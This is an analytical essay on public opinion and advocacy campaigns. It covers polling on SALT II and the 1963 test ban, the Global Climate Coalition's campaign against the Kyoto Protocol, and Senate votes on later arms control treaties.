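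These results settled an argument inside the Carter administration. The president's pollster, Pat Caddell, and the pollster Louis Harris had taken strong public support for arms control to mean that the public would back SALT II. Opinion analysts in the State Department and Bud Roper of the Roper Organization correctly thought that support for arms control was separate from support for the treaty. Graham, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in those years, says Caddell's view encouraged officials to concentrate on the details of the negotiations and leave winning public support until late.

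By then many people misunderstood the treaty. In January 1979 only 23% could name the United States and the Soviet Union as the countries involved, and by November only 38% could. In April Harris asked whether the agreement would make the Soviet Union cut back its missile launchers. Only 27% thought it would and 60% thought it would not, though the treaty required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 launchers and the United States none. Some of the 60% may have meant that Moscow would cheat. Officials mentioned the Soviet cuts only near the end of their speeches, because experts considered the missiles too few to matter. Graham considers this a serious mistake, since distrust of the American negotiators was closely tied to opposition to the treaty.

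### When opposition grew

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came after all five NBC/AP polls, so it cannot explain their results. Support did not fall after the invasion either. Among people who had heard of SALT II, Gallup found 34% for ratification and 35% against in October 1979, and 39% for and 36% against in March 1980. In a January 1980 Harris poll on Carter's responses to the invasion, 71% approved of his asking the Senate to delay the treaty, but people could evidently support a delay without thinking worse of the treaty.

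News of the Soviet brigade in Cuba fits the dates better, but it could account for at most the last nine points of the rise in opposition. Opposition had already risen from 7% to 17% by July, before the story broke. How strongly people seemed to connect the brigade with the treaty depended on how pollsters asked. In October Harris read out a statement that the Senate should refuse to ratify SALT II unless the troops left Cuba, and 63% agreed. The same month Gallup asked people who had heard about the troops to say in their own words what the United States should do. About 21% wanted the troops out, another 21% wanted the United States to do nothing, and 2% mentioned holding up SALT.

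Carter's unpopularity is harder to date. Harris asked people to rate his work on a SALT agreement five times between May and October, and the share giving him a good rating was 42%, 43%, 40%, 36% and then 33%. Most of that fall came after opposition to the treaty had started to grow, and people who disliked the treaty would naturally have rated his work on it lower. His overall approval was well below 50% when he signed the treaty. According to Graham, only a president with approval above 50% can lead public opinion on foreign policy, and by 10 to 15 points at most. This would explain why Carter's speeches didn't help the treaty, but not why people turned against it.

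The remaining explanation for the rise in opposition is the campaign against the treaty, and its timing fits fairly well. The Committee on the Present Danger and its allies had been attacking the treaty since 1977, but most people had not formed a view when NBC/AP began asking. Opposition first rose sharply between spring and July 1979, when the signing and the first Senate hearings put the treaty in the news and gave its critics an audience. But these events would have produced critical coverage even without any advertising. To separate the campaign's effect from that of the coverage, we would need a group of people who followed the news but never encountered the campaign, and no pollster had such a group.

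Graham thinks the Committee may have reduced support for the treaty by ten points at most, and he isn't certain it had any effect. His main evidence is that the public had begun to favour a stronger defence before these groups formed, and that the trend did not speed up once they were active. The few poll results Platt gives fit this account less well. The share of people who told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence rose from 8% in 1969 to 32% in 1978 and 51% in 1981. The rise was faster after 1978, but both the campaign and the invasion of Afghanistan took place in that period.

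The ten-point ceiling may also be the wrong measure, because it covers only lost support. In the NBC/AP polls, support among the whole public never fell by more than six points. More people moved from having no opinion to opposing the treaty, and a campaign could have contributed more than ten points to that shift.

Graham credits the opponents more with choosing their issues well than with changing people's minds. They talked about Soviet strength and American military spending, on which most people already agreed with them, and linked the treaty to those worries. They also claimed to have turned the public against SALT II, and no group that supported the treaty disputed this. Politicians who believed the claim would treat the Committee as influential with voters, whether or not it had changed any voter's mind.

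### Whether the public follows its leaders

The Committee wrote for journalists and officials. People who run such campaigns assume that opinion spreads from experts to the educated public and then to everyone else. Carter's officials assumed the same when they sent hundreds of speakers to address local opinion leaders. Graham looked for this pattern in four arms control debates between 1945 and 1980 and did not find it.

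His clearest case is the late-1960s debate over an anti-ballistic missile system, which would shoot down incoming warheads. Politically active and highly educated people came to believe that the system was unworkable and undesirable. The press covered the subject more than any nuclear question since the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, but the general public continued to favour missile defence.

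He also argues that educated people are quicker to follow events than to lead opinion. Gallup polled Americans in early 1950, before and after President Truman announced that he would build the hydrogen bomb, asking whether the United States should try again to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic weapons. Support rose from 49% to 69% among all respondents and from 50% to 79% among college graduates. Gallup had changed the question to take account of the announcement, so some of the rise may be due to wording. But both groups answered the same two questions, and support rose 9 points more among graduates than among all respondents.

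The evidence against leaders' influence is weaker for parties. Graham himself found that people who strongly approved of Nixon's performance opposed SALT I at first, but later supported it as Nixon presented it as his own achievement. He estimates that a conservative president can win over about 10% of the population in this way. National averages can also hide leaders' influence if Democrats and Republicans follow different leaders in opposite directions.

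### The Kyoto debate of 1997

The political psychologists Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook tested this possibility during the debate over the Kyoto Protocol. The White House held a conference on climate change in early October 1997, and heavy news coverage, along with advertising by business and other groups, continued until governments met in Kyoto in December. As the researchers describe in Resources, interviewers telephoned 688 adults between 1 September and 5 October 1997, before the conference, and a separate sample of 725 adults between 20 December 1997 and 13 February 1998.

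The debate got people's attention. The share who had recently seen a news story about global warming rose from 48% to 56%, and the share who had thought about it at least a moderate amount rose from 54% to 65%. People also answered questions about it faster, in 2.9 seconds on average instead of 3.3, which psychologists take as a sign of firmer opinions. Yet the averages barely moved on most questions. Before the debate 59% wanted the government to do a great deal or quite a bit about global warming, and afterwards 57% did. Willingness to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution fell from 77% to 72%. The larger changes appeared when the researchers compared strong Democrats with strong Republicans:

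| Share who agreed, before and after | Everyone | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Party gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming has been happening | 77% → 79% | 72% → 86% | 68% → 69% | 4 → 17 |
| It will happen if nothing is done | 74% → 75% | 75% → 76% | 67% → 55% | 8 → 21 |
| The government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 13 |
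| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut pollution | 71% → 80% | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

The researchers attribute this to the cues people took from politicians. Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, called global warming a problem that Americans had to address, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. People who knew little about the subject would have the most reason to rely on a leader they trusted. The party gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among those who said they knew little or nothing about the subject, and from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more.

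These groups are small, so their figures are less certain than they look. Resources does not say how many strong partisans each survey included. If there were about 120 from each party, chance could change a gap by some 15 points in either direction, which is more than any of the four changes in the table. The share of strong Democrats who at first thought warming had been happening, 72%, was also below the national average of 77%, so part of their later rise may just correct a low first reading. On foreign aid, the gap among better-informed people shrank by 20 points, which is hard to explain politically and suggests the data are noisy. Still, the gap widened on all four questions, as the researchers expected.

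If the widening is real, the surveys cannot show which part of the debate caused it, because presidential speeches, Republican criticism, news reports and advertisements all reached the public in the same three months. The researchers favor the explanation that party leaders were mostly responsible, which would mean the advertisers had a smaller role.

### The nuclear test ban

Graham reviewed 42 national and 18 state polls and concluded that most of the apparent shift in American opinion towards the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was an illusion created by combining the answers to two questions. The treaty, which prohibited all nuclear tests except those underground, is often used as an example of opinion changing in a treaty's favour. In the usual account, fear of radioactive fallout turned Americans against testing during the 1950s, and President Kennedy then won them over to a treaty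 after the Cuban missile crisis.

Pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should stop nuclear testing and whether it should agree with the Soviet Union that both would stop. On average, 60% wanted American tests to continue, but 67% supported an agreement. Surveys in 1955 and 1956 included both questions. In these, 15% wanted the United States to stop its hydrogen bomb tests and 80% did not, but 62% of those opposed, or half of the whole sample, would support an agreement that bound every country. Adding the 15% gives 65% support for a joint ban, seven years before the missile crisis. A researcher who compared an early poll about stopping American tests with a later one about an agreement would therefore find a large increase in support, even though opinion may hardly have changed.

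The results varied more than the word "stable" suggests. The standard deviation of support for a joint ban across the polls was 13.4 points, so support in a typical poll could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Graham attributes some of this variation to three unusual questions, one of which described the ban as a Russian proposal. Without them, average support rises to 73% and the results vary less. When pollsters asked about ratifying the treaty in 1963, at least 60% were in favour. General support for a test ban had carried over to a specific treaty, which did not happen later with SALT II.

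The episode also includes a campaign for arms control that failed to change opinion. Scientists and peace groups warned about fallout, and Adlai Stevenson, the 1956 Democratic presidential candidate, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. He did not make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too, and Eisenhower attacked the plan as unilateral. The share of the public with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest increase Graham found on any nuclear subject. But only about 10% to 20% ever gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or supporting a ban. Graham thought the campaigners judged public opinion by the mail they received and the size of their rallies, and so called for a halt, which most people rejected, instead of an agreement that already had majority support.

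### How much support is enough

From these cases Graham derives a scale of how far public opinion constrains a government:

- Below 50% support, opinion rarely influences decisions.
- From 50% to 59%, a popular president can ignore it, but doing so gives opponents an opening.
- From 60% to 69%, it can prevail over powerful opposition within the government.
- From 70% to 79%, the government acts on it and opponents usually don't challenge the decision.
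- At 80% and above, it overwhelms all opposition.

During the SALT II debate, 70% of the public favoured negotiating, so few politicians could oppose the talks themselves, and critics concentrated on the terms. The resulting treaty had the support of a plurality at best, which Graham says was too little to carry it through the Senate.

But he based the scale on the same four cases he uses it to explain, and one of them fits badly. About 65% of the public favoured a joint test ban in 1955, yet Eisenhower resisted negotiating one until 1957 or 1958, even though his officials had their own polls. Each level of the scale also spans only ten points, while measured support for a single treaty can vary by much more depending on how the question is worded, so anyone applying the scale has to choose which question to use.

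### Wording, and polls that campaigners paid for

Even a pollster with no stake in a treaty can find majorities who agree with arguments for it and against it. In October 1979, Harris asked people whether they agreed with a list of statements about SALT II. About 70% agreed that the Senate should ratify the treaty if military leaders said the United States could monitor a Soviet build-up, and 55% agreed that refusing to ratify could bring the country dangerously close to nuclear war. But 58% of the same sample agreed that the treaty did not adequately protect American security, so advocates on either side could have quoted the survey accurately.

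Campaigners who commission a poll can choose its wording. The Committee on the Present Danger's survey of March 1979, which it presented as "a Nationwide Scientific Poll of American Opinion", asked people to choose among five statements about SALT II. The largest group, 42%, said they would like to see "more protection for the United States" before supporting the treaty. A further 30% said they didn't know enough, 12% found the treaty disappointing but would support it, 9% strongly opposed it, and 8% strongly supported it.

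Few people would say they wanted less protection, and the statement named no particular risk. In an NBC/AP poll the same month, 79% said they had not heard enough about the treaty to have an opinion. The Committee's cautious-sounding option seems to have attracted many people with no settled view, whom the Committee could present as unconvinced by the treaty. The Committee's survey then told respondents that by 1985 Soviet missiles would be ten times as capable as American ones of destroying protected military targets. After hearing this forecast and no reply from the treaty's supporters, 48% were more inclined to oppose SALT II and 18% were more inclined to support it.

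In a result less convenient for the Committee, 61% of the people it polled said it would make little difference to them if one of their senators voted against the treaty. Another 18% said they would be more likely to oppose the senator, and 14% more likely to support him. When CBS and the New York Times asked in June about a presidential candidate who supported the treaty, 48% said they would be more likely to vote for that candidate. The Committee's result is probably closer to how people behaved, because most of them cared little about SALT II compared with other problems. When Harris asked in May 1979 what Congress most needed to deal with, 31% chose inflation and 2% chose a SALT agreement.

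## Internal documents and spending in the campaign against the Kyoto Protocol

Leaks and lawsuits have made public many of the papers that opponents of the Kyoto Protocol wrote for one another, so we can compare what they planned and believed with what they told voters and senators. Under the protocol, adopted in December 1997, developed countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. The American target was a 7% cut, and developing countries had no targets. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

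### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989. A year earlier, the NASA scientist James Hansen had warned Congress about global warming, and the Montreal Protocol had recently required chemical companies to cut ozone-depleting substances. The founders wanted to avoid similar rules for carbon. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from its tax filings, 18 pieces of testimony to Congress, 842 press mentions and interviews with officials.

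The coalition began with 16 member organisations and peaked at 79 in June 1991. Electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up 45% of the members on average. Oil and gas organisations made up only 15%, but one of them was the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that represented all the major oil companies. Brulle does not know who controlled the coalition. *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (2019), by the Climate Investigations Center, a research group critical of the industry, found that coal, oil and gas interests dominated the board and the committee that drafted most of the coalition's statements on science.

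Tax filings, which begin in 1994, record total spending of $8.3 million by 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. Dues tripled from $1 million in 1994 and 1995 to $3 million in 1996 and 1997, as governments moved towards binding limits. These sums exclude what members spent on their own lobbyists and most of the money behind the 1997 advertisements, which a separate organisation ran.

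### Negotiators, legislators and reporters

By September 1990 the coalition was using three arguments in Congress: the science was too uncertain to act on, limits would damage the economy, and any agreement had to include developing countries. It commissioned economists to support the economic argument. Its first study, in July 1989, forecast that a 20% cut in emissions by 2000 would raise power costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. A main author of several later studies has since said that the full cost of failing to act was deliberately left out of them.

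The coalition had mixed results at the international talks. It became a separate non-profit in 1991 because only recognised non-profits could take part in the 1992 Rio de Janeiro conference on the UN's framework convention on climate change. There it demanded that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. According to Brulle, it did so because developing countries would refuse, which would rule out binding limits for anyone. The convention contained no binding limits, so the coalition urged the Senate to approve it, and the Senate did so by voice vote in October 1992.

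Three years later the coalition sent 25 delegates to talks in Berlin but failed to stop governments from agreeing to negotiate binding limits. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". The coalition and several dissenting scientists responded with an attack on the report that *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) describes as major and organised. They accused Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that finding, of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. Governments endorsed the report anyway, and a former IPCC official quoted by Brulle called the attack "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition in October 1996.

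More than a hundred governments took part in the climate talks, and support for binding limits was strong among them. But 34 votes in the US Senate would be enough to block US ratification of any agreement they reached.

The coalition had already hired a public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison, which in July 1995 wrote it a plan for influencing key members of Congress. Under the plan, local business leaders would speak for the coalition in chosen districts and seek local media coverage, while an outside economist argued its case nationally. A November 1997 memo to the coalition's "State Leaders" covers the coordination of spokespeople against Kyoto. ClimateFiles, the Climate Investigations Center archive that holds the memo, describes this effort as astroturf. A legislator who read a constituent's objections in the local paper might not have known that a coalition in Washington had recruited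 that constituent.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution and the advertisements

On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but it warned Clinton what the Senate would reject. The order of events that year matters for judging the campaign:

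| 1997 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Introduction of the Byrd–Hagel resolution |
| June | Global Climate Coalition advertisement in the New York Times |
| 17 July | Testimony to a Senate committee by William O'Keefe, the coalition's chairman |
| 25 July | Senate vote of 95 to 0 |
| September | Launch of the $13 million advertising campaign |
| October to early December | Television advertisements |
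| 11 December | End of the Kyoto negotiations |

The $13 million campaign began after the vote, so it cannot have caused it. The June advertisement, reproduced in Inside Climate News' *GCC's 1997 Newspaper Ad Opposing the Kyoto Protocol* (2018), could have had some influence, but private lobbying is more likely to have affected the result. O'Keefe said that the coalition met members of Congress every week, and Brulle reports that it helped Byrd and Hagel round up support. However, O'Keefe had reason to claim credit, and the resolution was popular with senators of both parties. According to ProPublica's *S.RES.98*, 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats sponsored it, nearly twice the number of senators needed to block a treaty.

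The coalition and several trade associations ran the later advertisements through a new body, the Global Climate Information Project. The press put its cost at $13 million, more than the coalition recorded spending from 1994 to 2001. Oil, car and coal companies and several labour unions sponsored it. Mother Jones' *Mission* (1997) names the public relations firm Shandwick as the project's leader. The advertisements came from Goddard Claussen, the agency behind the "Harry and Louise" commercials against Clinton's health care plan.

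The campaign's slogan was "It's not global and it won't work". One commercial showed the price of a gallon of petrol rising from $1.29 to $1.79, an increase of 39%, to argue that the protocol would be costly. Another showed scissors cutting China out of a world map to criticise the exemption of developing countries.

The exemption argument proved accurate, since the finished protocol set no limits for developing countries. Mother Jones's objection that an unwritten treaty could not yet be called global or otherwise had little substance. The price argument was weaker. It came from an industry-sponsored study, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global Warming Ad Series* (1997) points out that the advertisers described an outcome as nearly certain when the study had only called it possible.

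Many of the newspaper advertisements in ClimateFiles' *1997 Newspaper Advertisements by ClimateFacts.org, Global Climate Coalition, trade associations and unions* name the groups that paid for them. An earlier one in the Washington Post lists several trade associations but no lead organisation, and ClimateFiles could not determine who organised it. It is also unclear how the $13 million was split between television and print.

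One poll found that only 6% of the public remembered the television commercials. Two thirds of those said the commercials had not influenced them, leaving about 2% of the public who might have said they were influenced. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, but commercials that so few remembered are unlikely to have moved national opinion much. The surveys taken before and after the autumn debate also found little change in average opinion.

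The advertisers may have been trying to change what officials believed about voters, rather than those averages. They bought time on CNN and next to Sunday morning political programmes, which politicians and their staff watch. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political advertising, told the Los Angeles Times that such campaigns aim to influence policymakers by "creating the illusion" of public concern.

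Ben Goddard, whose agency made the advertisements, said that Clinton began to take a more cautious negotiating position once they aired. Phil Clapp, an environmental campaigner who wanted a stronger treaty, agreed that they had changed the White House's position. Both men had something to gain from this claim, since Goddard was selling his agency's services and Clapp was explaining a defeat. Clinton's officials also had a good reason for caution before the first advertisement appeared, because 95 senators had voted in July to set conditions on the treaty.

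### The coalition's science primer

In December 1995 Leonard Bernstein, a Mobil employee who co-chaired the coalition's science committee, drafted a primer on climate change. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions was "well established and cannot be denied". The last five pages discussed "contrarian" theories, which attributed warming to other causes or questioned whether it was happening. Bernstein concluded that these theories offered no convincing argument against the standard account. The draft became public through two lawsuits brought by car dealers.

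Members of the coalition deleted those five pages before publishing the primer, according to ClimateFiles' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. The science committee instead approved a conclusion stating that claims that people had already significantly changed the climate "seem unsubstantiated", according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry*. In the month of Bernstein's draft, the coalition cited two scientists in its public bulletin, Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, whose arguments he had found unconvincing. It also told readers that there was no credible evidence that human activity had changed the climate.

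Some accounts have overstated the contrast between the coalition's internal primer and its public statements. In April 2009 the New York Times reported on its front page that the coalition had ignored its own scientists, and it published a correction a week later. According to SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists, the reporter had compared the primer with one public paper and overlooked a later version, which existed in some form as early as 1995. In that version the coalition accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about how fast and how much. Brulle's claim that the primer showed human-driven climate change to be an established fact also goes further than the primer's best-known sentence supports. That sentence, by Bernstein, was about the potential impact of emissions, and someone could accept it in 1995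 while doubting that people had already warmed the planet.

The deleted pages are better evidence of a gap between the coalition's private and public statements. Its own expert had told it that the contrarian theories were weak, and it kept promoting the people who held them. In a 2014 email, written long after he had left the industry, Bernstein recalled that he had spent his time with the coalition "unsuccessfully trying to get them to recognize scientific reality". His account, which HuffPost published in an article by a Union of Concerned Scientists writer, is consistent with the deletion of pages from his draft.

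### The 1998 communications plan

In April 1998 Joe Walker of the API circulated a draft of the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, which set out how to persuade Americans that climate science was uncertain. Twelve others had contributed to it, including employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility, and members of conservative groups such as the Marshall Institute and Americans for Tax Reform. Someone leaked the draft within weeks. It is unusually explicit about its aims (Walker, 1998).

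The goal was for a majority of the public to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science and so raise questions with Congress. Victory would come when average citizens and the media accepted those uncertainties, when news coverage gave weight to dissenting views, and when supporters of Kyoto appeared "out of touch with reality". The budget had three parts:

| Part of the plan | Main audiences | Budget |
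|---|---|---|
| Media programme, including five newly recruited scientists | Science writers, newspapers, talk radio and television | $600,000, plus advertising |
| Global Climate Science Data Center | Congress, journalists and industry | $5 million over at least two years |
| Direct outreach | Congress, state officials, business leaders, teachers and pupils | $300,000 |

The team needed $2 million by November 1998, when governments would meet in Buenos Aires, and planned to raise much of the money for the data centre later. It hoped to get the funds from the API, other trade associations and their members, and to pass them on through groups such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The school materials had a longer-term purpose, as the team expected that teaching pupils about uncertainty would "begin to erect a barrier" against later treaties like Kyoto.

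Walker and his colleagues explained that they wanted to talk about science because the cost argument opponents had relied on made the United States look as if it put its own lifestyle ahead of everyone else's interests. If Americans thought the science was weak, their negotiators could refuse concessions without seeming selfish. They also had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% said they were more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term, human-caused change. Like the Committee on the Present Danger's 1979 poll, the survey gave people only one side's argument, so it was a better guide to what an advertisement should say than to what people thought.

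Most of the proposed measures of success were counts of activity, such as how many legislators had received the team's materials, how many letters Congress got from constituents, how many articles raised questions about the science and how many teachers the team had reached. The team also planned to survey the public before and during the campaign, which could have shown when any change in opinion occurred. But it did not plan to compare people who saw the material with people who did not, or to measure changes in senators' votes.

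Four months after the $13 million in advertising, the plan states that there had been "little, if any, public resistance" to the treaty outside Washington. O'Keefe, by contrast, said the advertisements had been very successful in mobilising public opinion. The 6% recall figure and two national polls from 1998, which found strong majorities for ratification, support the plan's assessment.

The planners also disagreed about science with Harrison's firm, which the coalition had hired. The planners thought industry had "ceded the science" and left environmental groups to win over the media, while the firm's promotional material claimed that its work for the coalition had "turned the tide" of press coverage on climate science. Each had a financial reason to describe the past as it did, because Harrison was looking for clients and Walker's team was asking sponsors to pay for something new. Such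 documents are good evidence of people's intentions and plans, but not of which account of the press is right.

It is also uncertain how much of the plan was carried out, since it was a draft that still lacked approval and funding. The HuffPost article cites the career of Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who attributed most warming to the sun, as an example of the plan's methods. Soon received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade, and Robert Gehri of the Southern Company, a member of Walker's team, negotiated one of the grants in 2008. This shows that some of the same people later paid for similar work, but not that they were following a plan from ten years earlier.

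### Think tanks, hearings and newspapers

Brulle concentrates on industry and leaves the coalition's links with conservative think tanks to other researchers. The sociologists McCright and Dunlap (2003) argue in *Defeating Kyoto* that the conservative movement was a major reason the United States never ratified the protocol. By the early 1990s, they write, environmental groups and scientists had persuaded the public that global warming was a real problem. They set out to explain why its existence nevertheless became more contested in Washington as the scientific evidence grew stronger.

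Their study covers 1990 to 1997. They first describe how the major conservative think tanks promoted the view that warming was not a problem. They then trace the think tanks' connections with a small group of scientists known for criticising mainstream climate research, many of whom also had links to the fossil fuel industry. Finally, they find that these scientists became more prominent in both congressional hearings and major newspapers after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994.

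The timing suggests that the think tanks needed a change in control of Congress for their work to succeed. The majority party chairs the committees and largely chooses their witnesses. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the chairmen wanted to hear from scientists who criticised climate science, and the think tanks had such scientists ready. But the think tanks' contribution is hard to measure, because Republican chairmen might have found sceptical witnesses without any help. Their part in the rise in newspaper coverage is also hard to measure, because reporters cover hearings and quote the witnesses.

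More prominence in the press did not necessarily mean the sceptics were winning there. Walker's plan quotes Tom Wathen of the National Environmental Trust, who said after Kyoto that most stories no longer treated warming as a theory on which reasonable scientists could differ, as they had six months earlier. Wathen was praising his own side's work, but Walker's team, which had no motive to flatter him, agreed with him.

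McCright and Dunlap's explanation also fits the Senate's one relevant vote less well than it fits the hearings. The two conditions in the Byrd–Hagel resolution concerned the economy and developing countries, and the 20 Democrats who sponsored it were not an obvious audience for conservative think tanks. Scientific doubt did come up that day, when a senator had an article by Fred Singer, a leading critic of climate science, printed in the Congressional Record (1997). But the Senate could have passed the same text even if every member had accepted the IPCC's findings.

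### Whether the Senate would have rejected it anyway

Many of the protocol's critics would say that no campaign was necessary, because the treaty's cost and design made it unacceptable to the Senate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Seizing the High Ground*, written from the opponents' side, stresses that business, labour and farm groups all backed the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Unions worried that jobs might move abroad, and emissions with them, if American factories had to pay more for energy and Chinese or Mexican factories did not. In an autumn 1997 speech archived on GovInfo, a senator complained that the draft treaty left out more than 130 developing nations, including China and India, and could not possibly meet the resolution's conditions.

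A senator could vote for the resolution and still want a treaty, so the 95 votes do not mean that 95 senators opposed any climate treaty. Byrd, for example, told the Senate that warming was a global problem and hoped the resolution would help American negotiators get a truly global agreement, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Vol. I, No. 4*, a newsletter from that summer. At Buenos Aires in 1998, Clinton's negotiators tried and failed to bring in developing countries through emissions trading. By then the Lewinsky scandal had also weakened the president.

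This reply explains the Senate vote better than the advertising does, but the treaty's design and the campaign are harder to separate than it suggests. The coalition had been telling Congress since 1990 that developing countries must be included, and its economists supplied some of the cost figures. In June 1998 it circulated a study that put the protocol's direct cost at $2,700 for a family of four. That August a trade newspaper, citing a coalition-sponsored study, reported that the economic disruption could reach $120 billion, while the White House estimated costs of $7 billion to $12 billion. Senators might have worried about jobs and energy prices without the coalition, but we don't know how much less they would have worried.

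The Bush administration's talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition's members included the line that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Brulle cites this as evidence of the coalition's influence, and says in Grist that the campaign "achieved enormous success". But officials commonly thank the people they are meeting, and the line does not show what Bush would have done without their advice.

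The companies' own spending is more revealing. After Kyoto, O'Keefe promised to campaign hard against ratification, and the coalition and the Global Climate Information Project tried to raise money for another round of publicity. A former coalition official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there for it", and Brulle found no sign of a significant public relations campaign in 1998. Most members thought that the Byrd–Hagel resolution and the Republican majority already stood in the way of ratification, so they evidently saw no need for more advertising. This is weaker evidence about the years before the vote on the resolution, when the coalition's lobbyists were meeting members of Congress every week.

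## Senate votes on later arms treaties, and studies of lobbying

Between 1997 and 2010 the Senate voted on three arms control treaties that many of the same people opposed. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START but rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Obama administration signed a fourth, the Arms Trade Treaty, in 2013, but the Senate never voted on it. Polls showed majority support for all three treaties that reached a vote, so public opinion alone cannot explain why the Test Ban Treaty failed.

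| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | Public support | Industry | Military leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 29 | Broad | Chemical makers in favour | In favour |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 4 | About 80% | No large commercial stake | In favour |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 13 | About 57–80%, depending on the state | No organised opposition | In favour |
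| Arms Trade Treaty, signed 2013 | None | – | Little polling | Gun makers opposed | Little public part |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its main opponents in the Senate were Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Jon Kyl of Arizona. Outside the Senate, the Center for Security Policy, a Washington group led by a former Reagan official, organised former defence secretaries and other officials against the convention. They argued that the most dangerous countries would refuse to join or would cheat, and that foreign inspectors would burden American companies and learn their trade secrets.

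Chemical companies disagreed with the second argument, which was about them. Their trade association had helped work out the inspection rules, and it warned that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. Republican senators who worried about the burden on business were therefore hearing from the affected businesses that they wanted the treaty. In the Kyoto debate, by contrast, industry had supplied the cost estimates that opponents used.

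Industry support alone was not enough. The companies already favoured the convention in September 1996, when its supporters put off a vote they expected to lose. By April 1997 Clinton had accepted 28 conditions on ratification and agreed to reorganise the foreign affairs agencies, as Helms wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the convention, which required them to give up little because the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons. Bob Dole, whose doubts had helped to stop the 1996 vote, endorsed the convention the day before the 1997 vote, and Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, voted for it. Because the concessions and endorsements came within a few weeks of one another, it is impossible to tell from the vote which of them mattered most.

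### How the test ban treaty failed

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. According to Steinbruner and Gallagher's *If You Lead, They Will Follow*, public support for such a ban had been at 80% or higher since the last years of the Cold War, apart from a dip in 1997.

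Two accounts from opposite sides largely agree on how the treaty failed. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups that supported it, wrote the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Matthew Rees of the Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, spoke to Republican senators for *The Right Thing for Our Country*, now available from the Washington Examiner.

At first the opponents delayed. Helms refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol and some amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His refusal discouraged both sides from preparing for a debate they didn't expect to happen. The administration named no one to coordinate its case and turned to other matters, including NATO expansion, Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo.

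In April 1999 Kyl learned that the administration had arranged an international conference on the treaty for September, and he expected a campaign for ratification to follow. He and Paul Coverdell of Georgia began privately asking fellow Republicans for their views. By June they had found as many as 30 opponents. Of the 17 Republicans up for re-election in 2000, 16 said they would be happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, so that it would not come up during their campaigns. They evidently thought that the issue could hurt them if voters were paying attention, and that voters would forget it within a year.

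During the August recess Kyl and Coverdell compiled briefing books against the treaty and recruited former officials to speak to senators. Meanwhile the Center for Security Policy organised a letter to Lott from 52 opponents. By mid-September the count of senators against the treaty had reached 34, enough to block it. Helms still wanted 40 firm votes before allowing a debate, because he remembered opponents of the chemical weapons treaty weakening under pressure from the White House. On 21 September James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, spoke at a lunch for Republican senators and later met some of them individually or in small groups. By the end of the month 44 senators had promised to vote no.

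The treaty's supporters did not know about this count. In July all 45 Democratic senators had asked for hearings, and in September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to disrupt Senate business until Republicans scheduled a debate. On 22 September Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser and discussed whether Lott might call a sudden vote, which they thought unlikely. When they prepared a resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the following March, Lott offered them a vote within about a week.

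The treaty's supporters negotiated for more time and on 1 October agreed to 22 hours of debate, followed by a vote as early as 12 October. Some of them hoped to win over moderate Republicans, or to arrange a postponement if they were losing. Joseph Biden thought that if the treaty had to be defeated, it was better for the public to see who had defeated it.

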